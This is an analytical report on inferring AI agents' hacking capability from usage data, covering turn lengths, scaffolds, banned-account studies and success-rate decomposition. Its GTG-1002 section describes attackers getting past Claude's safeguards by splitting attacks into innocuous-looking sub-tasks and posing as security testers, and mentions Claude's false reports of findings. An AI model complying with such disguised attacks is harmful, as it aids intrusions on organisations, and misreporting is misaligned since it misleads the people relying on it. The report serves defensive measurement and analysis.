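Outside data are also less smooth. *AI Agent Autonomy* (jellyfishresearch, spring 2026) analyzed Claude Code telemetry separately for each model. With Claude Opus 4.6, the 99.9th-percentile turn length stayed at about 70 to 100 minutes. With Opus 4.7, it rose above 150 minutes during early adoption, then settled near 90. The new model may have been able to work for longer, or its first users may have been testing it on unusually large jobs. These figures include idle time, and in some of the longest runs, agents were waiting for automated software checks or looking for updates every ten minutes.

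In Anthropic's data, the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February, which could explain a drop even if nobody changed how they worked. If the new users produced as many turns as the existing users but none of the longest ones, the longest 0.1% of all turns would be the longest 0.2% of the existing users' turns, and the 99.9th percentile would fall to the old 99.8th percentile. Anthropic adds that people may have returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work.

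Anthropic also measured autonomy by how often people stepped in. Claude Code's default settings at the time required users to approve each action, but they could switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from checking every step to watching for problems.

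Later approval rates may not be comparable with these. Willison reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that Anthropic made automatic handling of approvals the default for new sessions on most plans from 14 August 2026, so a rise after that date would partly reflect the new setting.

The study's best evidence about ability comes from Anthropic's own staff, because it covers success as well as autonomy. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Claude judged the difficulty and success of these sessions. Anthropic also released Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 during this period, so better models could account for much of the improvement.

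### Deployment overhang

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, which it calls a "deployment overhang". At first sight, the overhang looks very large. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours, while the 99.9th-percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes.

Anthropic warns against comparing these figures directly. METR's five hours is how long the work would take a person, while the 42 minutes is how long the model actually ran, which also depends on its speed and the user's computer. A faster version of Opus 4.6, for instance, produces text 2.5 times as quickly. METR's agents also work without human interaction or real-world consequences, whereas in Claude Code the model pauses for feedback and users interrupt it.

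The difference in units could explain the whole gap between the two figures. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent that works seven times as fast as an expert would finish five hours of human work in about 43 minutes. The longest turns in Claude Code might therefore contain tasks about as hard as those at METR's 50% horizon.

The growth in turn length between model releases is better evidence of an overhang. If users had already been using all the autonomy the models could handle, they would have had little room to extend their runs. But the evidence is incomplete because Anthropic didn't report whether the longer turns succeeded. The short median turn adds little evidence, since small tasks, such as changing one line of code, don't need long runs.

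An overhang makes growing autonomy harder to interpret. Suppose testers find that a model can complete eight-hour hacking tasks, but users give it only one-hour tasks at launch. If they're giving it four-hour tasks a year later, realized capability may have risen a lot while staying below the evaluated level. For the strongest models, the tested horizon may also be uncertain, because METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

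### Time horizons estimated from usage

Appel and colleagues avoided the mismatch between clock time and human time by having Claude estimate how long a person would have needed for each task without AI. The estimates covered the November 2025 conversations and API records whose success Claude had judged. The researchers grouped the results using O*NET, a US catalogue of work tasks, and fitted a straight line to show how success changed with estimated human time.

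On the API, success fell from around 60% for tasks of less than an hour to roughly 45% for tasks of five hours or more, and the trend line crossed 50% at 3.5 hours. On Claude.ai, success fell so slowly that the trend line reached 50% only when extrapolated to about 19 hours. Anthropic (2026) says most of the sample came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, for which METR had measured a time horizon of about two hours.

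Because the lines are shallow, small errors in Claude's judgements of success would move these horizons a long way. The API line falls by about three percentage points per hour, so if Claude overstated success by three points, the horizon would be roughly an hour too long. The Claude.ai line falls by about one point per hour, so an error of five points would move that horizon by about five hours.

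The bigger difficulty is that a horizon depends on the tasks used to measure it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) treats a test's tasks as a sample from a wider distribution. METR chooses its tasks and assigns all of them to each model, but users choose what to bring to Claude and tend to avoid tasks they expect to fail.

Suppose a model succeeds at 80% of well-defined eight-hour tasks and 10% of vague ones. On a test with equal numbers of each, it would succeed 45% of the time. If users have learned to bring it well-defined tasks nine times out of ten, it would succeed 73% of the time in use. For the same model, the usage data would suggest a horizon of more than eight hours and the test would suggest a shorter one.

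Users also split their tasks. Suppose an eight-hour job has eight one-hour steps, and the model completes each correctly 90% of the time. If one mistake ruins the job, the model completes the whole job in only about 43% of unaided runs. If a user checks each step and can ask for one more attempt, the model completes each step 99% of the time and the whole job about 92% of the time. Much of that improvement comes from the user noticing the mistakes. Appel and colleagues think such feedback may explain why success falls so slowly on Claude.ai as tasks get longer.

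Splitting up work can also make tasks look shorter than they are. Anthropic (2026) noted in March that Claude Code divides coding work into smaller API calls, which the analysis labels as separate tasks. A long intrusion could similarly appear as hundreds of small tasks.

Appel and colleagues warn that a better model might not raise the horizon estimated from usage, because people may respond by bringing harder versions of similar tasks. The same could happen with a better scaffold. If a group's agent became good at attacking undefended networks and the group moved on to defended ones, the agent's success rate might stay the same or fall even though its ability had grown.

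### Longer requests and parallel agents

OpenAI has published more recent data on how long users' requests would take a person to complete. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) used a model to estimate this time for a 0.1% sample of individual Codex users who allowed OpenAI to train on their data. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of active users who made at least one request that would take a person an hour or more rose from 35.4% to 70.2%. The share who made at least one request that would take eight hours or more rose from 2.1% to 25.6%.

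More frequent use could explain part of this, because a user who sends more requests is more likely to send a long one. But if the chance of any one request being long had stayed the same, users would have needed to send about 14 times as many requests to produce the rise in eight-hour work, so they were probably also asking for larger tasks. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) describes the figures as directional, not exact, and they don't show whether Codex completed the tasks.

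Johnston and colleagues also measured clock time. On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee who used Codex had it working for 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile, employees had their agents working for about 71 hours in an average day, up nearly 88% since 7 April. The total can exceed 24 hours because it adds up the hours of agents running at the same time. Either three agents working around the clock or 71 separate one-hour jobs would produce about that total, so the growth isn't evidence that any single task became longer.

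The number of actions per prompt depends on the user's knowledge as well as the model. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives an average of about five when the user seemed to be a novice at the task and 12 when the user seemed to be an expert. The difference remained after controls for the kind of work, its value and the model family. Sessions with more expert users also succeeded more often, so longer chains of actions accompanied better results. But Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, and a session that went well may have made its user look more expert.

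The product around the model can also affect its autonomy. In June, Anthropic (2026) compared Claude Code with Claude's chat and Cowork products and rated the model's autonomy from 1 to 5. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average, and 0.26 points higher when the comparison was limited to Sonnet models. The median chat or Cowork conversation took 13 rounds to produce a blog post, while the median Claude Code session took one prompt. The products have different users, so this isn't a controlled experiment, but it suggests that a scaffold can increase autonomy without a better model.

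### When a longer hacking run means more ability

A better agent may finish the same hacking task sooner. On AISI's Zero Energy range, GPT-6.2 Astra was much faster than GPT-6 Astra, so a developer who treated long runs as a sign of ability would rank the two models in the wrong order. Users who improve their scaffolds could also shorten their runs.

A longer run is evidence of more ability when the agent succeeds at a task that takes an expert longer and can't be divided into independent pieces. In an intrusion, for example, an agent might need information from one machine to reach the next, then have to change its plan when that route fails. Completing 30 such steps takes more ability than completing five, whereas testing the same password on 30 unrelated machines only takes more time than testing it on five.

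If the task hasn't become harder, the developer can check whether a larger budget explains the users' results. Suppose the testers' agent succeeded in 30% of runs within 10 million tokens. If users raise their cap to 10 million tokens and reach 30% success on comparable tasks, they have matched the performance that the testers already measured. If they reach 50%, the larger budget can't be the whole explanation, and a better scaffold or a more skilled operator is more likely to have contributed.

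If the testers had stopped at a lower cap, they would have to rerun their agent with 10 million tokens before making this comparison.

An operator can also make an agent persist. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, a tester told an agent that had given up to keep looking. A scaffold could send that instruction automatically. This would raise realized capability if more runs succeeded, but it could also make many failed runs longer. In Claude Code, 17% of the interruptions Anthropic studied happened because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much.

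Autonomy can also rise because the operator accepts more risk. A professional tester who has promised not to disrupt a client's servers has good reason to approve commands one at a time, while a criminal may not care what breaks. Telling the agent never to ask questions can lengthen turns too. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, so an agent told not to ask would have to guess more often on hard tasks.

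Anthropic's API data include some highly autonomous security work. Claude gave an average autonomy score of 8.3 out of 10 to one group of tool calls in which agents tried to gain higher privileges and steal credentials, apparently as part of security exercises. People seemed to be involved in 67% of tool calls for complex tasks, which include finding previously unknown flaws, compared with 87% for the simplest tasks. But an agent that worked alone could receive the same autonomy score whether or not it broke in.

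## Tool chains and orchestration as signals

Logs can also contain direct evidence of the scaffold. Most of its code runs on the user's computers, where the developer can't see it. But the scaffold has to send the model instructions and descriptions of the available tools, so the developer receives these as part of the requests.

### What a scaffold leaves in the logs

The list of connected tools is usually the easiest part of a scaffold to recognise. Many scaffolds connect tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets a model use outside programs such as browsers and databases. If the list includes a network scanner and a password cracker, the user is probably doing security work, although the agent may never call either one.

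Repeated instructions suggest that a program is writing the requests. A program may send the same paragraphs a hundred times and change only the target's name, while people word their requests differently each time. According to Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report, the criminal who attacked about thirty AI companies kept a file for each target, and each file launched a standard workflow and handed the work to parallel agents.

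Sub-agents tend to produce bursts of requests that start at nearly the same time and share the same background text. GTG-10007, the Chinese-speaking group that researched flaws in security products, ran what Anthropic calls "agent swarms", in which a lead agent divided the work among many sub-agents. The group also saved target lists, stolen logins and standing instructions between sessions. In a log, this kind of memory appears as a new session that opens with notes from an old one.

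Agents that test and retry in a loop leave a repeating pattern of edits and tests. GTG-10007's agents studied a product's code, guessed where it might have a flaw, wrote an exploit and tried it on a laboratory copy, then kept editing the exploit until it worked. Some of this research continued while the group's members were away, so the hours of activity can also be a clue.

Lawful users leave the same traces as attackers. A software company that has agents fix bugs overnight will also have a tool list, saved notes, sub-agents and a test loop. Claude Code can start sub-agents without extra programming, so their presence doesn't show that the user built anything, and a product update could suddenly make them more common. A long loop may also come from a stuck agent.

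One developer's logs may record only part of a scaffold's activity. The French-speaking hacktivist in Anthropic's report had sub-agents compare findings from different AI models, and each developer would have seen only the work that involved its own model.

### The 832 banned accounts

In the largest published study of how attackers use a model, Guru and colleagues at Anthropic examined 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and Anthropic's investigators had found the accounts. The researchers chose them from a larger group banned in the same period because these accounts had enough detail about what the users did.

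The researchers summarized each account's activity and matched it to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour kept by MITRE, an American non-profit. ATT&CK lists tactics, or attackers' aims, such as getting into a network or stealing data, and techniques, the ways of achieving those aims. The researchers recorded 13,873 observations, covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques and sub-techniques.

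The median account used the model for 16 techniques. The average number of observations per account was about 17, so the dataset seems to mostly record whether an account used a technique, not how often. An agent that tested an exploit 500 times would then look much like one that tested it once.

Most accounts used Claude to prepare for attacks or to avoid detection. Far fewer used it for lateral movement (going from one machine to others inside a network).

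| Use of the model | Share of the 832 accounts |
| --- | --- |
| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 55.9% |
| Weakening or disabling defences | About 55% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a score from 0 to 100, the AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES). It has three parts:

- **Threat, up to 35 points:** how clear the user's intent is, how skilled the user seems, what threat intelligence suggests, and how the account tries to avoid detection. Claude grades skill from the user's prompts and tool use.
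- **Vulnerability, up to 35 points:** how far the model can enable the requested harm, and how risky the interface is. The API and agentic coding tools get the most points for interface because they can automate actions.
- **Impact, up to 30 points:** the actual or potential consequences, as judged by classifiers and investigators.

Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, because an attack usually fails if one of them is missing. Guru and colleagues add them instead. Suppose a user with clear criminal intent has Claude write working malware, but investigators find no victim. With 25 points for threat, 25 for vulnerability and none for impact, the user scores 50 by addition and zero by multiplication. Addition makes sense here because investigators would want to find this user before the malware reaches anyone. But it also means a user can score fairly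 high without having broken into anything.

### What the scores are related to

Neither the number of techniques nor the user's skill predicted the score well. Technique count had a correlation of 0.27 with the score, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, so it accounts for only about 7% of the variation in scores (0.27 squared). Because skill is part of the score, Guru and colleagues compared it with the rest of the score and found a correlation of 0.28.

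Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) found that the most skilled users used only a few more techniques than the least skilled, averaging about 20 compared with 16. Anthropic's explanation is that AI can now do technical work for people who couldn't do it themselves.

The way Anthropic found the accounts could also have weakened the correlations. Suppose the company notices unskilled attackers only if they try many techniques, but notices skilled ones after a few alarming requests. Unskilled attackers who used few techniques would then be missing from the data, so skill and technique count would look less closely related than they are among all attackers.

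Lateral movement was the strongest marker of a high score. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Some of this difference may arise because the score adds points for impact, whether actual or potential, and an attacker who moves through a victim's network has probably already caused harm or could easily do so. Lateral movement still helps an investigator decide which account to examine first, but it doesn't show that a user's agent succeeds more often than the testers' agent did.

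Of the 832 accounts, 80% used Claude Code. Accounts that used only the chat interface, only the API or only agentic coding tools had similar risk profiles. This is slightly surprising, because using the API or coding tools adds more points to the score than using chat. Either those points make little difference to the total, or chat-only accounts scored higher on other parts of the score.

The 80% figure is also a poor estimate of how attackers in general use Claude. Records of Claude Code sessions are more complete than API records, so Claude Code accounts were probably more likely to have enough detail to be included in the study. If so, the study underrepresents people who build their own scaffolds on the API.

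### The claim that scaffolding marks the most dangerous actors

Guru and colleagues argue that scaffolding will increasingly separate the most dangerous actors from the rest. Their main evidence is GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for the group behind the espionage campaign the company disclosed in November 2025. It got the maximum score of 100, although it used only 30 techniques across 13 tactics. Dozens of medium-risk actors had similar profiles, and several low-risk actors used more than 30 techniques.

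This is good evidence that technique count is a bad measure of danger, but much weaker evidence that scaffolding is a good one. An account needs full marks for threat, vulnerability and impact to reach 100. Anthropic believed GTG-1002 worked for a state and had confirmed that the group broke into important organisations, so the group might have scored almost as high with a much simpler scaffold.

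A better test would record the scaffold behind every account and compare rates of confirmed intrusion. Suppose 80 of the 832 accounts had scaffolds that linked several stages of an attack, and 24 of those 80 broke into a target, compared with 75 of the other 752. The success rates would be 30% and about 10%. Researchers would then have to compare attackers who had similar skill and similar targets, because skilled attackers may be better both at building scaffolds and at breaking in without them.

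Having a scaffold may also be becoming a less useful marker. In June 2026, Anthropic called the type of scaffolding a more durable way to tell actors apart than the techniques they used. By September, it reported that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every class of actor it investigated. If every actor has an agent framework, investigators will have to compare how well those frameworks work.

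### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days mapping it and banning accounts. The roughly 30 targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

The group had built a framework around Claude Code and connected it to standard, publicly available security tools through MCP. A person entered a target, and the framework split the attack into small jobs for sub-agents, such as scanning for weaknesses or checking whether a login worked. It tracked progress and combined the results, so work could resume days later without anyone reconstructing what had happened. Anthropic says the custom programming mostly connected existing tools and added few new abilities.

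The sub-agents' instructions left out the wider purpose, so each job looked legitimate on its own. Dividing the work this way made the framework efficient and helped it get past the safeguards, and it would make the campaign harder to recognise from individual requests. The operators also told Claude that they worked for real security firms and were testing defences.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the speed, number and pattern of requests. People chose the targets and decided when to go from reconnaissance to exploitation, whether to use stolen logins and which data to take. Anthropic estimates that they made perhaps four to six critical decisions per intrusion campaign.

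The human share of the work depends on whether one counts time or important decisions. In Anthropic's example of finding and exploiting a flaw, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In another example, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results. The operator's share was between about 1% and 14% of the total time in each example, but it would be far larger if one counted important decisions.

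The 80 to 90% figure also leaves out most of the work that made the automation possible. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called building the framework the hardest part and "human intensive". He thought the campaign would otherwise have needed a team of about ten. That saves a lot of labour, but it doesn't show that the agent could do anything those people couldn't.

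The operators mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends off, according to CyberScoop. A framework that could run without people could have worked all night, so waiting for human approval probably slowed it down. Claude's false reports were part of the reason, because the operators had to check its output. The framework could confirm some exploits automatically, but people still reviewed the findings before the next stage.

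Outside experts disagreed about how much of this was new. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf" and that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, such as the attackers' server addresses, that other victims could have looked for. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared these privately. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, made a similar complaint and suggested that Claude's false reports might explain why so few of the intrusions succeeded.

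Murray's explanation is plausible, but the low success rate is hard to interpret. Large companies and government agencies may be hard for anyone to break into, and nobody knows how often a human team would have got into the same 30 targets.

Anthropic's 90% figure is the share of the work that Claude did, and Claude could have done that much while failing in most of its attempts. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, described a success rate instead when he asked why models would give attackers what they want 90% of the time. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* also quotes him doubting that attackers could get models to do things "that nobody else can".

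Beaumont is right about the standard tools, and Anthropic agrees that the group relied on them. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, replied that this is what one would expect. The disagreement is about what Claude added by choosing and combining the tools. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, pointed out that Anthropic hadn't shown which tasks AI sped up compared with standard tools, or how often people had to intervene. The fixed-script control suggested for Incalmo would help separate Claude's contribution from that of the tools.

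The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1263* lists 34 reports on the campaign, but they are mostly news articles about Anthropic's own account, so they add little independent evidence. One repeats the claim that Claude made thousands of requests per second, which Anthropic corrected the day after publishing its account. The corrected figure is thousands of requests at the peak, often several per second.

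The GTG-1002 campaign shows that an expert with a good scaffold could use Claude for most of the work in a real intrusion. It does not show that the group's agents exceeded the tested level, even though they got through whole intrusions seven months before a model first finished the British AI Security Institute's range The Last Ones, in April 2026. Agents in the range had no human help, while GTG-1002's operators checked results and approved each major stage. The victims' defences may also have been easier or harder to get past than those in the range, and the campaign gives no success rate to compare with a test score.

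### A workflow that reacts by itself

In GTG-1002's framework, a person had to approve the major steps. The Russian espionage actor that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 removed people from at least one important part, the loop in which agents rebuilt its malware until security products no longer detected it. Other workflows set up phishing websites, sent the emails and watched for victims.

The human operator in these workflows mainly edited Claude Code "skills", which are files of instructions for particular tasks. Anthropic's logs would therefore contain few human messages about individual attacks, but occasional changes to the instructions used in all of them. If an edit made the workflow more successful, a developer might be able to see the scaffold improve while the model stayed the same.

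GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations and stole a lot of data, including email from at least eight of them. However, people still directed some of the work inside victims' networks, and the thefts don't show how much the rebuilding loop contributed. To judge the loop, one would need to know how often the agents had to rebuild the malware and how often they succeeded. One would also need to know whether the new version then escaped detection on a victim's computer, because passing the actor's own checks only shows that it worked in testing. Anthropic claims only that attackers can "at least in theory" now adapt faster than defenders.

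### Public attack frameworks

GTG-1002 needed skilled people to build its framework, but others can now download one, such as PentAGI, which Anthropic says reproduces much of the same scaffolding. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) describes intrusions that used ARTEX and similar frameworks. In *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, Dekel and Fakterman (2026) tracked campaigns that used autonomous agents.

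Another framework, CyberStrikeAI, divides an attack, from reconnaissance to the final report, among 44 agents. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) reports that the security company TrendAI examined three servers that attackers had left exposed. On one of them, an attacker had used CyberStrikeAI against at least 19 organisations over a short period in October 2026. Each organisation had a report in the same format and an index of evidence.

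TrendAI says the attacker subjected these 19 organisations to "validation activity", meaning the framework checked possible weaknesses, so 19 isn't a count of victims. The uniform reports are strong evidence of automation, but they don't show whether the attacks succeeded, because a framework can also produce a tidy report on a failed attack.

The other two servers belonged to operations in which people did more of the work. In one, a human attacker used AI to plan and to develop tools, and stole land and business records from a server that still had its default password. In the other, an experienced operator used AI only to write tools and scripts, and ran at least six campaigns between January and October. More automation evidently didn't mean more success in these three cases. TrendAI concludes that AI has given attackers a larger workforce, but that they are still "looking for unlocked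 doors". Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, likewise found a campaign in which an agent searched for targets by itself, but the confirmed damage came from manual exploitation.

Download counts for public frameworks mostly measure interest, though they would be easy to collect. Students, defenders and journalists download attack tools, and automated systems may fetch the same file many times. Suppose people download a framework 20,000 times, but only 2,000 people get it working, 100 point it at a real target and five break in. If a news story doubled downloads, the number of successful attackers might not change. The count would also leave out copies shared privately and private frameworks like GTG-1002's.

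A download also doesn't show which model the user connects, how large a budget they allow, or whether they improve the framework. The choice of framework matters too, since PentAGI and Strix differed in their false reports.

Evaluators can download a public framework and run it with a new model on their own test tasks to learn roughly what a user can achieve without writing any code. The model's developer may also be able to recognise the framework's standard instructions in its own logs. If users with the same framework and budget do much better than the evaluators on comparable tasks, they must have changed something else or brought more skill.

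### What ATT&CK leaves out

A list of techniques omits the order of the steps, the number of failed attempts and the reasons for each decision. An attack in which an expert types every command can therefore have the same ATT&CK profile as one in which an agent chooses every command. Guru and colleagues noted that ATT&CK had no entries for an agent that coordinates a whole attack, changes its route in response to what it finds or acts without human input. They proposed adding categories that span multiple techniques.

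The study used version 18 of the catalogue, which MITRE has since updated. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), version 20, released on 13 October 2026, added techniques that involve AI. It also added an AI-assisted attack on the Mexican government's infrastructure. Earlier entries described by MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense covered getting access to AI tools and querying public AI services. Entries like these record that an attacker used AI, but that isn't enough to distinguish a chatbot user from someone with a framework of 44 agents.

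Changes to the catalogue can also create false trends. In April 2026, MITRE split "Defense Evasion", the largest category in the study with 84.4% of accounts, into two tactics, "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment". If Anthropic repeated the study with the new version, an account whose user disguised malware and disabled a security product would count under two tactics instead of one, even though the user's behavior hadn't changed. Researchers would have to reclassify the old observations before comparing the two periods.

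The Center for Threat-Informed Defense also maintains Attack Flow, which joins the evidence from an incident into a sequence. The sequence is closer to what a measure of orchestration needs, because it can show that one step led to another. The measure would also have to record who chose each step and what happened when a step failed.

### Counting orchestration

A developer could start by counting dependent steps. A step is dependent if it uses something the agent obtained in an earlier step, such as a login found on one machine that works on the next. The table compares two invented attacks that use the same 12 techniques.

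| Measure | Attack A | Attack B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ATT&CK techniques | 12 | 12 |
| Human messages that chose the next step | 30 | 3 |
| Longest chain of dependent steps without such a message | 2 | 11 |
| Failed steps after which the agent found another route | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Confirmed result | Entered the customer database | None |

These attacks would look identical in an ATT&CK profile, but the other counts show that the agent in attack B coordinated far more of the work. Attack A still succeeded, perhaps because its operator was an expert or its target was easy. The developer therefore needs to record an attack's result separately from its orchestration.

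Human messages also need sorting by how much they contributed, as in the penetration-testing experiment by Yu and colleagues. GTG-1002's operators reviewed Claude's findings and could send it back for more work, so their approvals were more than a simple "go ahead".

Guru and colleagues say that Anthropic is developing ways to detect several of these behaviours, including autonomous execution over many steps and changes of route chosen by the AI. Detecting them in suspicious accounts is easier than measuring them across all users. An 11-step chain that runs through several sub-agents on the API may look like 11 short tasks. The developer could look for links between them, such as a file name reported by one sub-agent and then used by another, but this would mean examining customers' data much more closely than counting tool calls does.

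## Separating more use from more capability

Suppose a developer does this count and finds that successful attacks on hard targets rose sixfold in three months. Better scaffolds could explain the rise, but so could more runs or a larger share of runs against hard targets.

To separate these explanations, let N be the number of runs, w the share of runs that belong to one type of task, and r the success rate on that type. Then

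total successes = N × Σ (w × r),

where Σ means adding up over all task types. A change in N is a change in volume, a change in the shares is a change in task mix, and a change in r is a change in success within a task type. For the average user, only a rise in r can be a gain in realized capability.

### Two quarters of hacking runs

The table gives invented figures for two quarters, with two versions of the second.

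| | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2, same success rates | Quarter 2, hard success doubles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy runs | 900 at 40% | 2,400 at 40% | 2,400 at 40% |
| Hard runs | 100 at 5% | 600 at 5% | 600 at 10% |
| Easy successes | 360 | 960 | 960 |
| Hard successes | 5 | 30 | 60 |
| All successes | 365 | 990 | 1,020 |
| Overall success rate | 36.5% | 33% | 34% |

In the middle column, successes on hard tasks rose sixfold although no agent improved, because users made three times as many runs and the share of runs on hard tasks doubled from 10% to 20%. Total successes rose by 625. Tripling the runs at the old overall success rate would have added 730, but the shift towards hard tasks reduced that gain by 105.

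In the right-hand column, agents have also become twice as likely to succeed at hard tasks. Hard successes rise twelvefold, but the overall success rate falls from 36.5% to 34%. A developer that tracked only the overall rate would think agents had got worse. If it tracked only the count of hard successes, it would notice the improvement but could mistake a twofold improvement for a twelvefold one.

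The figures that matter are the hard success rates of 5% and 10%, but the 5% comes from only five successes in 100 runs. That result is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 2% to 11%, so hard success may not have risen at all. An imperfect judge would make the change even harder to detect. A judge that accepted 90% of real successes and 5% of failures would report rates of 9.3% and 13.5%, making a doubling look like a rise of less than half.

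In real usage data, volume, mix and scaffolds often change together. Johnston and colleagues found that weekly active users of OpenAI's Codex increased more than fivefold between January and June 2026. Between 1 March and 11 June, the share of active users who used at least one "skill", a reusable set of instructions and tools, rose from 5.4% to 26.6%. Skills are part of the scaffold, so this is good evidence that scaffolds were changing, though some skills came preinstalled. But these figures don't include success rates for each type of task, so they can't show whether the skills made agents more successful.

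The task mix can also shift a lot in a few months. In Anthropic's study of expertise in Claude Code, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026, while writing and data analysis grew from about 10% to 20%. A change of that size in the mix of hacking tasks would be enough to move the overall success rate by several points.

### Choosing the weights

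Demographers met the same problem when they compared death rates in populations of different ages. The sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for it in 1955, which Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025) set out in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*. Applied to success rates, it splits the change in the overall rate into two parts:

mix effect = Σ (change in share × average of the old and new success rates)

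within-type effect = Σ (average of the old and new shares × change in success rate).

In the right-hand column of the table, the overall success rate fell by 2.5 percentage points. By Kitagawa's method, the shift towards hard tasks lowered it by 3.25 points, and a higher success rate on hard tasks raised it by 0.75 points.

The method needs only shares and rates, not individual records, so it suits data that researchers must keep confidential, as Oaxaca and Sierminska point out. A developer could therefore apply it to the output of a system like Clio, if the categories stayed the same in both quarters. Adding noise for privacy would still be a problem in a category with five successes.

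Taking averages is a choice, however. If the developer measured the mix effect with the old success rates, it would find a fall of 3.5 points from the mix and a gain of 1 point within types. With the new rates, it would find a fall of 3 points and a gain of 0.5. The difference is small here, but the choice of rates can change the conclusion. Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, compared the death rates of men and women in 139 subsets of intensive-care data. Switching the group used as the reference reversed the sign of at least one component in 27 subsets with ordinary linear regression, and in 76 with a large pretrained model. Most of these reversals weren't statistically significant, but some were.

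The same thing can happen with hacking runs. Suppose 80% of last quarter's runs attacked web applications, with 40% success, and 20% attacked network devices, with 20% success. This quarter, 60% attacked web applications, with 30% success, and 40% attacked network devices, with 50% success. The overall success rate has risen from 36% to 38%. If the developer measures the effect of the new mix using last quarter's success rates, the mix lowered the overall rate by 4 percentage points, and changes in users' success within each target type raised it by 6. Using this quarter's success rates, the mix raised the overall rate by 4 points, and changes within each type lowered it by 2.

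Kitagawa's averages would give a mix effect of zero and a gain of 2 points, which hides the disagreement. Quintero and colleagues recommend reporting both directions. A developer worried about capability would do better still to keep the task types separate. Success against network devices rose from 20% to 50%, and a decline in attacks on web applications doesn't make that rise less important.

### Choosing the task types

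A success rate within a type is informative only if the type is narrow. Suppose the "hard" category in the first example contains both undefended networks, where agents succeed 17% of the time, and defended ones, where they succeed 2% of the time. If 20% of hard runs are against undefended networks, the category's success rate is 5%. If that share rises to 53%, the rate doubles to 10%, and the change would wrongly appear in the decomposition as improvement within a type.

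Narrower categories reduce this error but leave fewer runs in each, so the success rates become less certain. Automatic sorting can also miss the features that matter most. For example, a log may record that an agent attacked a company network but not whether anyone was defending it.

The developer also has to classify a task's difficulty based on the task as it stood before the agent started, not on how the run went. If tasks counted as hard whenever the agent needed many retries, a better scaffold would solve some of them at the first attempt. Those tasks would move into the easy category, leaving only the most difficult ones in the hard category. The success rate on hard tasks could then fall because agents had improved.

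In Anthropic's Claude Code study, among sessions that ran into trouble, such as errors or failed tests, 15% of those with expert users ended in verified success, compared with 4% of those with novices. This gap may understate the advantage of expertise. Experts ran into trouble less often, and when they did, the work was probably harder, since the estimated value of a troubled session roughly doubled from the lowest level of expertise to the highest.

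In June 2026, Anthropic broke down the gap in autonomy between Claude Code and its chat and Cowork products. About two thirds of the gap arose because people delegated more when asking for the same kind of output, and the rest because they asked for different kinds of output. A developer could break down the gap in success rates between two attack scaffolds in the same way, if it could tell which runs succeeded.

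### More groups and a better best user

The decomposition works for averages because doubling the number of runs doesn't alter the average success rate. The best user is different. Suppose every group that tries to improve its scaffold has an independent 1% chance of finding one that solves a task no existing scaffold can. The chance that at least one of n groups finds it is

1 − 0.99^n.

This probability is about 10% with 10 groups and about 95% with 300. No group has become more skilled, but the best group can very probably do more than before. The increase is real, because that group can reuse its new scaffold or give it to everyone else. Growth in use therefore raises the best user's capability, and the developer can't subtract that gain as if it only reflected more use.

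*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* reports a similar effect for prompts. The researchers estimated the probability that each of many prompts would produce an unwanted answer, and found that the highest probability rose predictably as they drew more prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method assumes later prompts come from the same distribution as earlier ones. Scaffolds are less predictable because people copy the good ones and build on them.

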